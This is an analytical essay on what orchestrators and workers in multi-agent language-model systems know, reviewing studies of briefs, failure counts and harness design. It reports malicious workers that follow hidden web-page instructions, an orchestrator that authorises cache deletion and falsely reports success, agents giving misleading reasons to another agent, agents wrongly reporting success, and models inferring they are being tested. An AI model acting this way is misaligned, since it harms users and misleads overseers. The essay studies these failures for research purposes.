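The tuple $(I, C, T, M)$ of instruction, context, tools and model in *AOrchestra* puts an exact boundary around a worker. The worker can use only the tools in $T$ and conditions only on $I$ and $C$, so the rest of the orchestrator's history isn't part of its input. For the data worker in the billing example, the four parts might be:

- $I$: Convert every customer record and invoice to the new provider's format. The work is complete when the totals match and the provider's format checker accepts every record.
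- $C$: The format documentation, and an earlier worker's finding that 40 records have no postcode.
- $T$: Read-only access to the old records, and a folder for the converted ones.
- $M$: A cheap model, because the conversion is routine.

This brief leaves out the deadline, the finance director and the reason for the move. It can also leave out the support staff who use the live database, because a worker with read-only access can't overwrite their work. Limiting a worker's tools can therefore reduce how much it needs to be told, just as an orchestrator doesn't need to know who approves deletions if its harness blocks them.

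AOrchestra's context field mostly holds findings from earlier attempts. One of its test questions asks how many of twelve Chinese zodiac figures in a 2015 museum exhibition have a visible hand. The first brief included catalogue numbers that the orchestrator had guessed. These belonged to unrelated drawings, so the second brief told the next worker to avoid them. A later worker ran out of time but found that the snake's sleeves covered its hands, and the orchestrator added this to the next brief. It gave the correct answer, 11, after ten attempts.

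To measure how much this selection helps, AOrchestra's developers compared three versions of the system that differed only in the context field. They ran each version on 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require web searches and multi-step reasoning.

| What the context field contained | Reported score |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so that the worker had only its instruction | 86% |
| The orchestrator's entire context | 84% |
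| Context that the orchestrator selected | 96% |

The scores for each difficulty level fit slightly different totals of 84%, 84% and 92%. Either way, selecting the context added only four to six correct answers out of 50, which is suggestive but too few for confidence. The developers think workers without context lacked clues from earlier steps, while those given all of it also got a lot of irrelevant material. If so, withholding most of the context from a worker can improve its results, provided the orchestrator passes on the right parts.

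However, the experiment probably didn't test what happens when workers don't know the purpose. AOrchestra's prompt for GAIA workers includes the user's original question "for reference", in a field separate from the context. If the developers kept that prompt for the comparison, all the workers knew the overall task, and the experiment varied only what they knew about earlier attempts.

A further test shows that an orchestrator needs skill as well as the facts. When a small model, Qwen3-8B, replaced Gemini 3 Flash as the orchestrator and the workers stayed the same, the GAIA score fell from 80% to 57%. Both orchestrators received the same questions, so the gap comes mainly from how each handled them. Training the small model on about 2,000 examples of good orchestration raised its score to 68%, but it also made 56% more attempts, which may account for part of the gain.

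### Vague briefs and conflicting decisions

Anthropic addressed its duplicated semiconductor searches by having the orchestrator write fuller briefs. Each worker now gets an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear task boundaries. The orchestrator needs the most information to set the boundaries, because where one piece ends depends on what the other pieces are. A worker with clear boundaries can do its task without being told that other workers exist. The brief also has to be right from the start, because the orchestrator waits for its workers to finish and can't redirect them while they work.

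Early versions of Anthropic's system sometimes created 50 workers for a simple query, so the company added rules to the orchestrator's instructions. Simple fact-finding gets one worker, a direct comparison gets two to four, and complex research gets more than ten. These rules replace some of the judgment that would otherwise depend on understanding what the user wants, though the orchestrator still has to classify the query.

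Some work doesn't divide well. Anthropic said in June 2025 that tasks were a poor fit for multi-agent systems when all the agents needed the same context or the parts depended heavily on one another, and it gave most coding as an example. Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, went further in *Don’t Build Multi-Agents* (2025) and advised developers to avoid most divided designs. In his example, an orchestrator has to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. It assigns the moving background to one worker and the bird to another. The first builds scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original, so the orchestrator has to combine two mismatched pieces.

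Copying the original request to both workers would tell them the main fact about the task's purpose, but Yan thought this was not enough. In real use, the request often develops over several turns of conversation, and the orchestrator may have looked at files before splitting the task, so the original request lacks many details that affect its interpretation. He wanted agents to share full records of their work, not only individual messages. Even with full records, workers running at the same time can't see what the other is doing, and they may draw the bird and the background in different styles.

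The second problem has more to do with decisions than with missing facts about the situation. Two workers could both know the customer, the deadline and the overseers and still choose different styles. The orchestrator could specify a style in the briefs, but only if it foresaw that the workers might choose differently. Half-paid invoices cause the same problem in the billing example, where dividing the task better solves it without giving any worker more information.

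Ten months later, in *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) narrowed his advice. He still recommends against letting several agents write code in parallel, but reports that systems work well when one agent writes and others contribute advice or review. Cognition has one agent write code and another review it, and the reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58% of them severe. The review worked best when the reviewer started without any of the writer's context. Yan attributes this partly to models making worse decisions as their input grows. He also thinks that a reviewer that hasn't seen the user's instructions is freer to question them, for instance if the user asked for something insecure.

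Cognition thus found that it helped for the reviewer to lack some information, including what the user wanted. But the system still needs that information. The writer uses the user's instructions to decide which of the reviewer's findings to act on, which Yan describes as key to avoiding endless loops and work that nobody asked for. Knowledge of the task's purpose stays with one component, although here that component writes the code itself.

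Cognition has also built managers that split up jobs lasting a week or so. Yan reports that these managers assume their workers have information they lack, and that they give overly detailed instructions, which causes trouble when the managers don't know the code well. Reid and colleagues call this sort of failure a deficient theory of mind, meaning that an agent makes wrong assumptions about what other agents know, want or will do. To write a good brief, the orchestrator has to know what the worker lacks. Yan's evidence is one company's experience, without a controlled comparison of shared and separate context, but Anthropic's independent experience with vague briefs supports the same conclusion.

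### Failure counts

Several attempts to count failures give some idea of how often missing information is to blame. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) draws on 1,642 records of complete runs from seven multi-agent systems, which failed at between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. Six experts identified fourteen types of failure from about 150 runs, and a language model then labelled the whole collection. Flaws in the system's design made up 44.2% of the failures, misalignment between agents 32.3%, and poor checking of the results 23.5%. Another chart in the paper gives a more even split of about 37%, 31% and 31%, so the exact figures are uncertain.

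Cemri and colleagues did not sort failures by whether a component lacked information, but their categories can be roughly regrouped that way. Failing to ask for clarification accounts for 6.8% of failures and losing the conversation history for 2.8%. Adding unexpected restarts of the conversation and agents withholding information from one another brings the total to roughly 13%. In another 12.4%, agents didn't know when to stop, and a brief with clear success criteria might have prevented some of these failures. A further 11.8% involved disobeying the task specification, and 13.2% involved a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions. In these last two categories, the agent mostly had the information it needed but didn't use it.

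The missing facts could be mundane. In one run, a supervising agent told a worker to log in to a phone app with an email address and a password. The app's documentation, which the worker had read, gave the phone number as the username. The worker tried the email address anyway and reported only that the login details were wrong. The supervisor never asked about the username format, and the task failed after repeated attempts. The supervisor lacked a deployment fact about the app, and knowing more about who wanted the job or why would not have helped.

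The share of failures caused by bad task decomposition varies a lot between systems. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) attributes about 34% of the failures of one coding system, AutoGen-Code, to bad decomposition, and none of the failures of two other systems. The 34% figure matches ten failures out of 29, so the sample was probably small. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* has no separate category for decomposition errors.

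These counts may not apply well to systems with strictly isolated workers. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the fourteen types come from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace, and that some types, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. It instead lists delegation problems such as "scope distortion", a narrower problem related to disobeying the task specification. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) found that 63% of the failures it collected from GitHub belonged to types with no counterpart among the fourteen. The runs that Cemri and colleagues studied also used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may follow instructions better without being any better informed.

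### Los Alamos and Oak Ridge

People have also worked on parts of a secret project without knowing its purpose. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman describes a group that ran punched-card calculating machines at the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The Army had recruited young men with engineering ability straight from high school and told them nothing about the numbers they were processing. They finished three problems in nine months. When Feynman took over, he insisted that they had to know what they were doing, and Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got special permission for him to explain the work to them in a lecture. Feynman wrote that telling them was all he had to do, and that they then finished nine problems in three months, which is nine times the earlier rate.

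Feynman's own account includes other explanations for the increase in speed. The previous supervisor, Stanley Frankel, had stopped supervising the group and was making a machine print tables of arctangents. The group also began running two or three problems at once on cards of different colours. OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, credits the coloured cards with the increase. Los Alamos National Laboratory credits Feynman's refinement of the process, which it says cut one calculation from three months to less than three weeks. Nic Lewis, a historian the laboratory quotes elsewhere, says the mathematician Naomi Livesay programmed the machines and led their operators, so Feynman wasn't the only person directing the work. The lecture probably helped, but nobody can tell how much of the ninefold increase it caused.

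The lecture also gave the group two kinds of knowledge. The men learned that they were helping to fight a war, and began to work at night without supervision. They also learned what the numbers meant, for example that a higher pressure meant the bomb released more energy. The second kind is more relevant to AI workers, because there is no obvious reason to expect a language model to work harder if it knows there is a war. Feynman says that the men improved the programs and found a fast way to correct mistakes. They noticed that an error on one card affected only the nearby cards in each cycle, so they recalculated about ten cards around it while the full deck of fifty kept running. To find this method, they had to understand the calculation, but perhaps not the bomb.

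In an earlier episode, the workers needed to know much less. Before the machines arrived, women with mechanical calculators tested the procedure. Each did a single operation, such as cubing a number, and passed the card on. This was far faster than having each person do every step, and it matched the speed that Frankel and Feynman expected from the machines. The women didn't need to know what the results were for, because Frankel had worked out the sequence in advance. Knowing the purpose seems to matter more when workers can change the method.

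Withholding facts was dangerous at Oak Ridge, where a plant separated the explosive form of uranium. Most of the staff didn't know what the plant was for. The Army knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb required and concluded that the plant would never have enough in one place to be dangerous. Neither the Army nor the staff knew that water slows neutrons, so that much less uranium is enough for a deadly reaction in a solution. The physicists at Los Alamos knew this, but they didn't know how the plant handled its material. The danger became apparent only when one of them, Emilio Segrè, visited and the staff told him that they would handle the purified solution in the same way as the ordinary one.

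A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without the physics. Feynman objected that people couldn't follow such rules unless they understood how they worked, and the colonel gave way. The staff then set up groups to make their own calculations, and the engineers redesigned the plant. They had mainly lacked a deployment fact, what the material could do, rather than the purpose of the work. Los Alamos had that fact all along, so moving a fact to the centre doesn't guarantee that it will be available when someone needs it. Likewise, an orchestrator that knows the billing database is live could fail to prevent an accident if it gets no report of the worker's actions until the worker's final message.

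### Overseer facts and self facts

The evidence that withholding facts about a task's purpose from workers harms results is reasonably consistent, though much of it is anecdotal. It is strongest where a worker has to interpret a loose instruction or could improve the method, and weak where someone has fixed the steps in advance. Cognition's reviewer even did better without the user's instructions. In all the AI systems that worked well, however, a component that directed or filtered the work had information about what the user wanted.

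None of these sources tested what happens when an orchestrator or a worker lacks overseer facts. Anthropic's four requirements for a brief don't mention who approves or checks the work. Yan's advice to share full records would pass on any overseer facts in them, but he recommends it to prevent misunderstood tasks and conflicting choices. Cemri and colleagues count a run as a failure only if the system misses its objective, so a run that skipped a required approval and still completed the task would count as a success. Their results can't show whether overseer facts matter for anything except completing the task.

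Cemri and colleagues come closest with a change to ChatDev, a system in which language models play the staff of a software company. The agent acting as chief product officer sometimes ended a conversation without the chief executive's agreement. They changed the workflow so that the chief executive always had the last word, instead of relying on the agents to respect its authority, and the success rate rose by 9.4%. The chief executive was also a language model, so the result is weak evidence about human overseers, but it fits the suggestion that a harness can enforce an approval without any AI component needing to know much about it.

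The evidence on self facts covers only how the system fits together. AOrchestra's instructions for one benchmark include a warning that every worker starts in a fresh container, an isolated software environment, so delegating again loses the previous worker's changes. The orchestrator needs this information to divide the work. The instructions also give the number of attempts remaining and the cost of each available model. They don't cover how developers trained the orchestrator or whether it might be replaced, and the system performs well without those facts in its instructions. The model may have learned some of them in training, so the result doesn't prove that they are useless.

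AOrchestra also gives its orchestrator a deployment fact that the workers don't get. On two of the three benchmarks, the orchestrator's instructions name the benchmark, and on one of these they add that submitting the work triggers the official tests. The workers' standard instructions for the same benchmarks don't name them, though a worker might still recognise the question. The developers probably didn't intend this as a safety measure, but it means the orchestrator can tell it is taking a test and the workers may not be able to. The orchestrator doesn't need this information to do its job. For GAIA, the name mainly explains why answers must be short and precise, and the developers could have asked for that without naming the benchmark.

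## Combining results and handling exceptions

After sending out the briefs, the orchestrator has to read what the workers return, judge it, reconcile conflicting results, change the plan when something fails, and decide when the job is finished. In the billing example, the checking worker might report that every trial invoice is a hundred times too large, while the data worker reports that its conversion succeeded. How much the orchestrator must know to resolve this conflict depends partly on how much of the workers' output it sees, which ranges from everything in some designs to almost nothing in others.

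### Status entries and full context

Patel (2026), in *Dynamic Attentional Context Scoping*, tested a design in which the orchestrator normally holds only a status entry of at most 200 tokens for each worker. The entry gives the worker's name and task, whether it is running, blocked, waiting or finished, a summary of its latest output, and how urgently it needs attention. When a worker reaches a decision it can't make alone, it sends the orchestrator a question. The harness then loads that worker's full context, including its earlier exchanges with the orchestrator and its partial output, and keeps only the short entries for the others. The full context stays loaded only until the orchestrator has answered.

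Patel compared an orchestrator with short entries to one that received every worker's full context at every question. With three scripted workers, the first answered 96.7% of questions correctly and the second 60%. With ten, they answered 90% and 21%. The gap was smaller when live language models replaced the scripts and wrote their own questions. The scores were then 80% and 63% with three workers, and 84% and 63% with five.

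The scripted results probably exaggerate the benefit. Ten full contexts totaled about 2,900 tokens, and the model could read about 200,000, so lack of room can't explain the 21% accuracy. Perhaps the orchestrator often couldn't tell whose question it was answering. The gain of 17 to 20 points with live workers is probably a better estimate, though it comes from one small model and two sets of tasks.

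Most of Patel's workers also had unrelated tasks. One wrote a search tree while another surveyed research on language models, so there was no overall task for the orchestrator to understand. Only one group of five workers had connected tasks, building successive stages of a recommendation system in which each stage depended on earlier ones. Patel designed this case to favour the orchestrator that saw everything, but the orchestrator with short entries still did better, at 94% against 57%. An orchestrator can apparently coordinate dependent work from summaries if it can load the details when a worker sends a question, but between questions it has far less information about each piece than the worker does.

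### Judging work through other workers

A status entry is useful only if it is true, and an orchestrator often can't check this independently. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied orchestrators that can't change files themselves and must authorise a worker to make each change. The orchestrator sees a roster of four workers. Depending on the task, the roster may label each worker with its model, how powerful that model is, or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's model family. These labels can be false. One worker has a risky goal, such as following instructions hidden in a web page, and the other three work for the user.

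In one run, the user asked for more disk space and suggested using an installed cleaning tool, whose script deleted every cache directory. The orchestrator gave the job to an outside worker, which it mistook for a member of its own family because the roster had reversed the family labels. That worker ran the script, while the real family member only inspected it. Another worker checked the result after the deletion, and the orchestrator reported success.

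The study covered 1,890 tasks and sixteen combinations of orchestrator and harness. When another worker's evidence contradicted the risky worker, the orchestrator still followed the risky worker's advice or let it act in 72% of cases on average. Reversing the family labels raised the share of tasks in which the orchestrator obtained the risky answer, from 25.9% to 74.6%. In tasks where an answer recommended something dangerous, a safer answer was available 84% of the time but decided the outcome only 25% of the time.

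Only 760 of the study's 27,826 runs are in its category for authority that persists after a contradiction, so the 72% figure probably rests on a small part of the data. A language model graded the runs, although its grades agreed fairly well with experts' grades on a sample. In the examples Mao and colleagues describe in detail, the models behind the workers change along with the labels, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

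The orchestrator often had no contradiction to weigh. It received no evidence against any answer in 73.2% of tasks when it could choose how many workers to consult, and in 48.8% even when it had to consult all four. A safer answer reached the orchestrator in 65.6% of tasks under a harness called OpenCode but in only 20% under another, OpenClaw, even when OpenClaw had launched every worker the orchestrator asked for. The risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator corrected itself before the first action, compared with 56.5% if it did so afterwards.

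In the disk-space case, the orchestrator had information about what the user wanted but needed a deployment fact, which was what the script would do. The worker that inspected the script had better access to that fact, as workers often do for facts of this kind. The orchestrator then depends on the worker to report the fact and on the harness to deliver the report.

### Catching errors when results come together

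Even an orchestrator that can't check the work directly can compare one result with another. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models the value of this. Suppose $n$ workers handle separate pieces, each worker errs independently with probability $p$, and a single surviving error spoils the final result. If a combiner simply joins the pieces, the chance of failure is $1-(1-p)^n$. If a central component sees all the outputs and catches a share $d$ of the errors, each error survives with probability $1-d$, and the chance of failure becomes

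$$1-\bigl(1-p(1-d)\bigr)^n.$$

If ten workers each err 5% of the time, the combined result fails in 40% of cases. Catching three quarters of the errors reduces this to 12%.

The model takes $d$ as given, but in a real system $d$ would depend on what the central component knows. That component can notice that two workers used different currency units without knowing why the firm is changing provider, because errors like this show up as disagreements between workers. To notice that the data worker left out the old invoices, it has to know that the firm needs them, which follows from a purpose fact. Errors of this kind may not show up at all, since every worker could have followed its brief perfectly.

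*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared several structures in 260 configurations with the same tools and computing budgets. In the independent structure, workers run separately and a combiner joins their outputs end to end. In the centralised structure, an orchestrator directs the workers over several rounds. In the decentralised structure, the agents debate with one another without an orchestrator. The table shows the change in average score relative to a single agent.

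| Type of task | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Common office tasks | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The centralised structure beat the independent one on all four tests. But on a further test, which involved work at a computer's command line, the centralised structure scored 19% below a single agent, while the independent structure scored 2% above it. Every divided system did badly at Minecraft planning. The single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item, whereas the centralised system assigned one worker to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every worker could already see.

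Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent systems and only 4.4-fold in centralised ones. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text that the agents produced. The divided systems failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent.

The comparison is weaker evidence for the relocation claim than it first appears. The independent combiner didn't compare the workers' outputs, so the results show only that it helps if something reads them. In Kim and colleagues' formal description, every agent also starts with the task specification, so the experiment varied which agents communicated and didn't test workers that weren't given the purpose. Decentralised systems beat centralised ones on three of the four tasks, so whatever knowledge comparing outputs requires doesn't have to be in one place.

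Combining results also seems to be what orchestrators do worst. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems in *SwarmBench*. To limit how much an orchestrator could rely on its own knowledge, they barred it from using tools or answering by itself, and hid part of the task's context from it. A language model graded how well each orchestrator split the task, delegated the pieces and combined the results. Scores for combining were consistently the lowest, and weaker models fell furthest behind on it. One likely reason is that an orchestrator can assign a survey of fifty papers without understanding them, but to merge ten drafts into one survey it has to understand at least what the drafts have in common.

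### Replanning without reading the results

Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) built a system, described in *Kaer*, that separates these jobs further. Its planner, a language model, never reads anything the workers write. Each worker sees its own instruction and any earlier results it needs, but not the overall task or the plan. Ordinary code passes successful results from one worker to the next. A worker that fails chooses a reason from a fixed list, such as a missing required file or an error in the instruction.

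The planner receives this reason along with the user's task, the current plan and a register of what each worker can do. It can then change the plan with seven operations, such as giving the piece to another worker or inserting a new step. If a change requires a capability that the user hasn't authorised, the system asks the user. This design is meant to improve security, since a malicious worker can't pass instructions to a planner that doesn't read its messages.

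The system is a good test of what replanning requires, because the planner is given the purpose but hardly anything that the workers find. Mallick and colleagues ran fourteen tasks, each with an obstacle that the user's request didn't mention. They compared the system with a version in which failing workers could report why in ordinary text, and with Magentic-One, whose orchestrator reads every reply. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded with the model gpt-5.6-sol.

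| Obstacle | Planner gets fixed reasons | Planner gets written failure reports | Orchestrator reads every reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker or tool fails | 92% | 96% | 96% |
| The necessary steps are unknown at the start | 44% | 64% | 80% |
| The place or format of the data is unknown | 55% | 60% | 100% |
| All tasks | 64.3% | 74.3% | 91.4% |

When a tool breaks, the planner does almost as well without details, because the remedy is usually to retry or use another worker. It does much worse without them when the next step depends on what a worker learned. A worker that learns where the missing data is can report only that it didn't find the information, so the planner can't direct any worker there. In these cases the planner mostly lacks deployment facts, which it can't infer from the task. The difference between the first two columns is less certain than their difference from the third,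 because with a related model, gpt-5.6-terra, written reports did slightly worse than fixed reasons. Magentic-One also differs from the other two systems in ways besides what its orchestrator reads.

Magentic-One's better-informed orchestrator was also much easier to manipulate. With gpt-5.6-sol, Magentic-One blocked 35% of attacks by a malicious worker, while the system with fixed reasons blocked 92.3%.

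Some failures never reached the planner. In one task, the initial plan didn't cover all the places where the firm kept customer complaints. Every worker completed its piece and reported success, so nothing prompted the planner to revise the plan. Mallick and colleagues then added a separate call to the same language model to compare each result reported as successful with the instruction. This cut successful attacks to about a quarter on gpt-5.6-sol. On deepseek-v4-pro, whose workers often wrongly reported success, it raised completed runs from 29 to 38 out of 70. The planner still saw only fixed reasons. The part of the system that judges results can therefore be separate from the part that changes the plan, and each can have information that the other lacks.

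A harness can also take over part of the last step. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a system for long research questions, the orchestrator can create tasks, wait for them, use a shared message board and prepare a report, but the harness gives it the tool for sending the report to the user only after a series of checks. One check waits until every task has ended and every worker is idle, or until a time limit expires. Workers that finish their tasks move on to reviewing. The orchestrator still has to write a good report, but it doesn't decide alone when the work is complete.

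### Garicano's model of exceptions

In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano published a model that explains why workers tend to pass problems they can't solve to a manager. Because learning to solve each type of problem has a cost, it is efficient for workers to learn the common types and refer the rest to a specialist, who sees enough of the rare ones to make learning them worthwhile.

Suppose each worker meets one problem per unit of time and solves a share $q$ of them. Every problem it refers takes up $h$ units of the manager's time. A manager with $n$ workers receives $n(1-q)$ referrals, and has no time to spare when

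$$h \times n \times (1-q) = 1.$$

If workers solve 90% of their problems and a referral takes 0.2 units of time, one manager can serve 50 workers, or 100 if they solve 95%. As workers improve, fewer managers are needed, and only the most unusual problems still reach them.

In Garicano's original model, the knowledge at different levels doesn't overlap. The manager has no reason to learn how to solve common problems, because the workers solve them without asking. Later versions, which he developed with Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, assume that managers know everything the workers know and more. The original assumption seems closer to Patel's orchestrator, which holds almost none of a worker's details until a question arrives. Neither version fits perfectly, because the orchestrator then loads the details it needs, whereas Garicano's manager must already know the answer.

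Under the model, the workers in the billing example would know the difference between cents and dollars, because they use it on every invoice. The orchestrator would hold facts that matter only when something goes wrong, such as whether the new provider can start a week late or what the firm would give up first to meet the deadline. These are largely purpose and deployment facts. A refused approval is also an exception, so the orchestrator may need to know why the finance director refuses requests, unless the harness refers all refusals to a person. An ordinary exception in a billing move seems unlikely to require the orchestrator to know how its developers trained it.

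The analogy is imperfect. Garicano's hierarchy exists because learning takes people time and effort, but a language model can serve as both orchestrator and worker with the same general knowledge, without extra training. Room in the context is still scarce, so the analogy applies better to facts from the particular job than to knowledge from training.

It also assumes that workers can recognise and describe the problems they can't solve. The workers who processed complaints didn't know that some were missing, much as the staff at Oak Ridge didn't know that they had a question about water. The fixed reasons in Mallick and colleagues' system make referrals easy to handle, which lowers $h$, but they also omit information the planner would need to solve many of the problems.

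### Small orchestrators directing larger models

Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) found in *ToolOrchestra* that the orchestrator doesn't have to be the most capable model in the system, even if it needs a broad understanding. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, to direct much larger ones, including GPT-5. In training, the orchestrator could choose among search tools, programming tools and other models, and received a reward for solving the task, keeping cost and delay low, and following the user's stated preferences about which tools to use. The table compares it with other arrangements on HLE, a benchmark of hard questions from many disciplines. The costs are averages over HLE and a second benchmark.

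| Arrangement | HLE score | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with basic tools only | 4.7% | 1.3 cents |
| Qwen3-8B directing other models, untrained | 30.6% | 27.6 cents |
| Qwen3-8B directing other models, trained | 37.1% | 9.2 cents |
| GPT-5 with basic tools only | 35.1% | 30.2 cents |
| GPT-5 directing other models | 21.2% | 17.8 cents |

The small model can't answer these questions itself, so most of the subject knowledge must come from the models it directs. It does need information about what each model is good at. Su and colleagues gave it a short description of each one, written by another language model that had been shown attempts at ten sample tasks. They also varied the available tools and their prices during training so that the orchestrator would learn to use the descriptions instead of a fixed preference for one model. With a set of models it had never seen, its HLE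 score fell to 22%, but it still scored highest, and four of the six untrained orchestrators lost a larger proportion of their scores.

GPT-5 did worse as an orchestrator than by itself, mainly because it sent most of its calls to the weaker GPT-5-mini. The comparison between the two orchestrators therefore reflects GPT-5's poor delegation as much as the small model's skill. HLE questions have short answers and involve no deadline, approvals or live database, so the results don't show that a small model could run a billing move. In the AOrchestra tests, replacing a stronger orchestrator with the same small model lowered the score considerably, and training recovered only about half of the loss.

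Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has trained an orchestrator on a larger scale. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes Kimi K2.5 as the only industrial system in its survey whose orchestrator training is publicly documented. By Moonshot's account, K2.5 can direct up to 100 workers. Its training used a measure to distinguish real parallel progress from extra workers that only make a run look parallel.

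When Gao and colleagues tested K2.5 in their own harness, it ran more workers at once than any other model and was the most consistent open model on the delegation tasks. But its average score was 32.8%, ninth out of ten, and it was particularly bad at assembling tables from web searches. GPT-5.4 came first with 50.5%, and the small Qwen3-30B came last with 25.2%, about the same as the best worker model working alone. Learning to delegate apparently doesn't teach a model to combine its workers' results, and a small orchestrator seems to do best when one worker can supply the whole answer.

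### More knowledge or different knowledge

On this evidence, an orchestrator usually has different information from its workers, and often less. It has the user's request, the plan, the status of each piece and some idea of what each worker can do. The workers have far more detail about their own material, and many orchestrators see only a summary of it. The overlap is largest when the orchestrator combines results, which requires it to understand some of what the workers understood, and current models struggle most with this step.

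The claim that situational awareness moves into the orchestrator holds up well for facts about the task's purpose. In Mallick and colleagues' system, only the planner sees the overall task. Many facts about the deployment are different because nobody withheld them. A worker discovers where the data is or what a script deletes, and this information reaches the orchestrator only if the worker reports it and the harness passes the report on. If either step fails, the orchestrator lacks a fact it needs and the system performs worse.

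Giving an orchestrator facts about itself may even do harm. In the mixed teams that Mao and colleagues studied, orchestrators gave workers from their own model family about 20 percentage points more of the tasks than an even split would. Su and colleagues likewise attribute GPT-5's reliance on GPT-5-mini to a preference for models related to itself, though GPT-5 may have misjudged the cheaper model. When Mao and colleagues hid the identity labels from one orchestrator, 20 of 24 measures of vulnerability improved across three harnesses, but lasting harm rose slightly in two of them. Proving to the orchestrator that the labels were genuine increased lasting harm in all three. An orchestrator that doesn't know which workers share its origins has to choose among them on other grounds, such as their past results.

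## What workers know without being told

Leaving a fact out of a worker's brief keeps the worker ignorant of it only if the worker can't learn it some other way. The claim that situational awareness moves into the orchestrator depends on this, because it applies only to facts that the workers lack.

A worker can know something from training, from what it reads in the brief or infers from it, or from what it comes across while using its tools. The table illustrates this for the data worker and the checking worker in the billing example.

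| Kind of fact | From training | From the brief | From tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Why firms usually change billing providers | The name of the new provider's format | Emails stored next to the records |
| Deployment | How companies set up tests and live systems | A mention of the trial mode | Whether the records look real and commands take effect |
| Overseer | That people usually review such work | An approval rule in the success criteria | Refused commands, or a log file with an engineer's name |
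| Self | That it is a language model, which people can retrain or replace | That its result goes to another agent | A model name in a settings file |

A narrow brief affects each source differently. The brief includes the worker's tools, so a narrow one limits what the worker can observe. With access to a single folder, the data worker can't find the emails about a possible buyer. The designer has less control over what the worker infers from the brief, because it must contain enough information to do the job. The worker can tell what the firm sells from the records, and roughly when the move is happening from the invoice dates. A narrow brief doesn't remove anything the model learned in training.

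### Knowledge in shared weights

Developers often use the same model as orchestrator and worker, or two models from the same company. Training stores what a model learns in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so two copies of a model start with the same knowledge.

Some of that knowledge is about the model itself. In 2024, Laine, Chughtai and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests seven components of situational awareness. One part measures whether a model can tell if a short piece of text comes from a test or from real use. *As a Language Model* (2026) reports that base models, trained only to predict text, score above chance on questions about their own situation, and that models further trained to follow instructions score noticeably higher. The further training therefore seems to strengthen self-knowledge that base models already have, so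 a developer couldn't prevent that knowledge just by leaving it out of the final stage of training.

Removing documents about language models from the training data might not be enough either. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports five tasks in which researchers further trained models on examples that only implied a fact. The models could then state the fact directly and use it in new tasks, without writing out any reasoning. This sometimes worked even when models failed to infer the fact from the same kind of examples in a prompt. GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5. The tasks were artificial, and the paper includes a call for more realistic ones that bear on safety.

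Training can also help a model interpret what it sees later. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes models that use facts from earlier training data to infer what explains new examples. Similarly, a worker might have learned from training that a company tests its models with invented customer records. If its brief then contains records that look invented, it could conclude that this is one of the company's tests, although that information was in neither the training data nor the brief.

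Training alone mostly supplies general facts. A worker may know that developers replace language models regularly, but it can't have learned this firm's deadline in training, or that its own replacement is due next month if nobody had set the date yet. General knowledge also has no effect until the model connects it with its own case, as the amnesiac in Berglund and colleagues' illustration must do. The model may make that connection easily, though. *As a Language Model* finds that the standard formatting around a conversation makes models speak of themselves as language models, and developers normally run workers with that formatting too.

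Dividing a task does little to concentrate a model's general knowledge about itself in the orchestrator. If the orchestrator and the workers run on the same model, they all start with whatever it knows about how people train, test and replace language models. A developer could choose a less knowledgeable model for the workers, but that is different from leaving facts out of their briefs, and it would probably make the workers less capable too.

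### Inference from briefs and tools

Carlsmith's concern that a system might unexpectedly infer a strategically important fact applies to workers as well as orchestrators. A designer can check which facts a brief states, but it is much harder to list everything a capable model could infer from it. For example, designers can easily keep knowledge of where a system and its parts are running in a separate component, but a system might develop that knowledge even if they withhold it.

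A model with a narrow task can still make such inferences. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus's only task was to find a piece of information in a longer text, but it also speculated that someone had inserted the information "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

Access to someone's messages reveals much more. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a company in which four employees each had a personal AI agent to staff a project for them, and a fifth agent represented the manager. Each agent could read its own employee's messages and calendar. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, had to take different tasks, one of which meant working with a colleague called Bob. Their agents received a broad instruction to handle the staffing. Private messages showed that both women wanted to avoid Bob because of harassment and sexist comments.

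Of 140 agents on open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob. No instruction mentioned him, so the agents had inferred this purpose fact from what they read. When another agent kept asking for reasons, 107 of the 135 gave false or misleading ones. Stronger confidentiality instructions reduced the share of agents that disclosed the employee's preference from 71% to 1%, but the agents could still read all the messages.

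These agents had no orchestrator and acted for different people, so they weren't workers in an orchestrator-worker system. But a worker with access to a mailbox would be in a similar position. If it reported only its result, it could know something about the purpose of the work that the orchestrator didn't, which is the opposite of what the relocation claim predicts.

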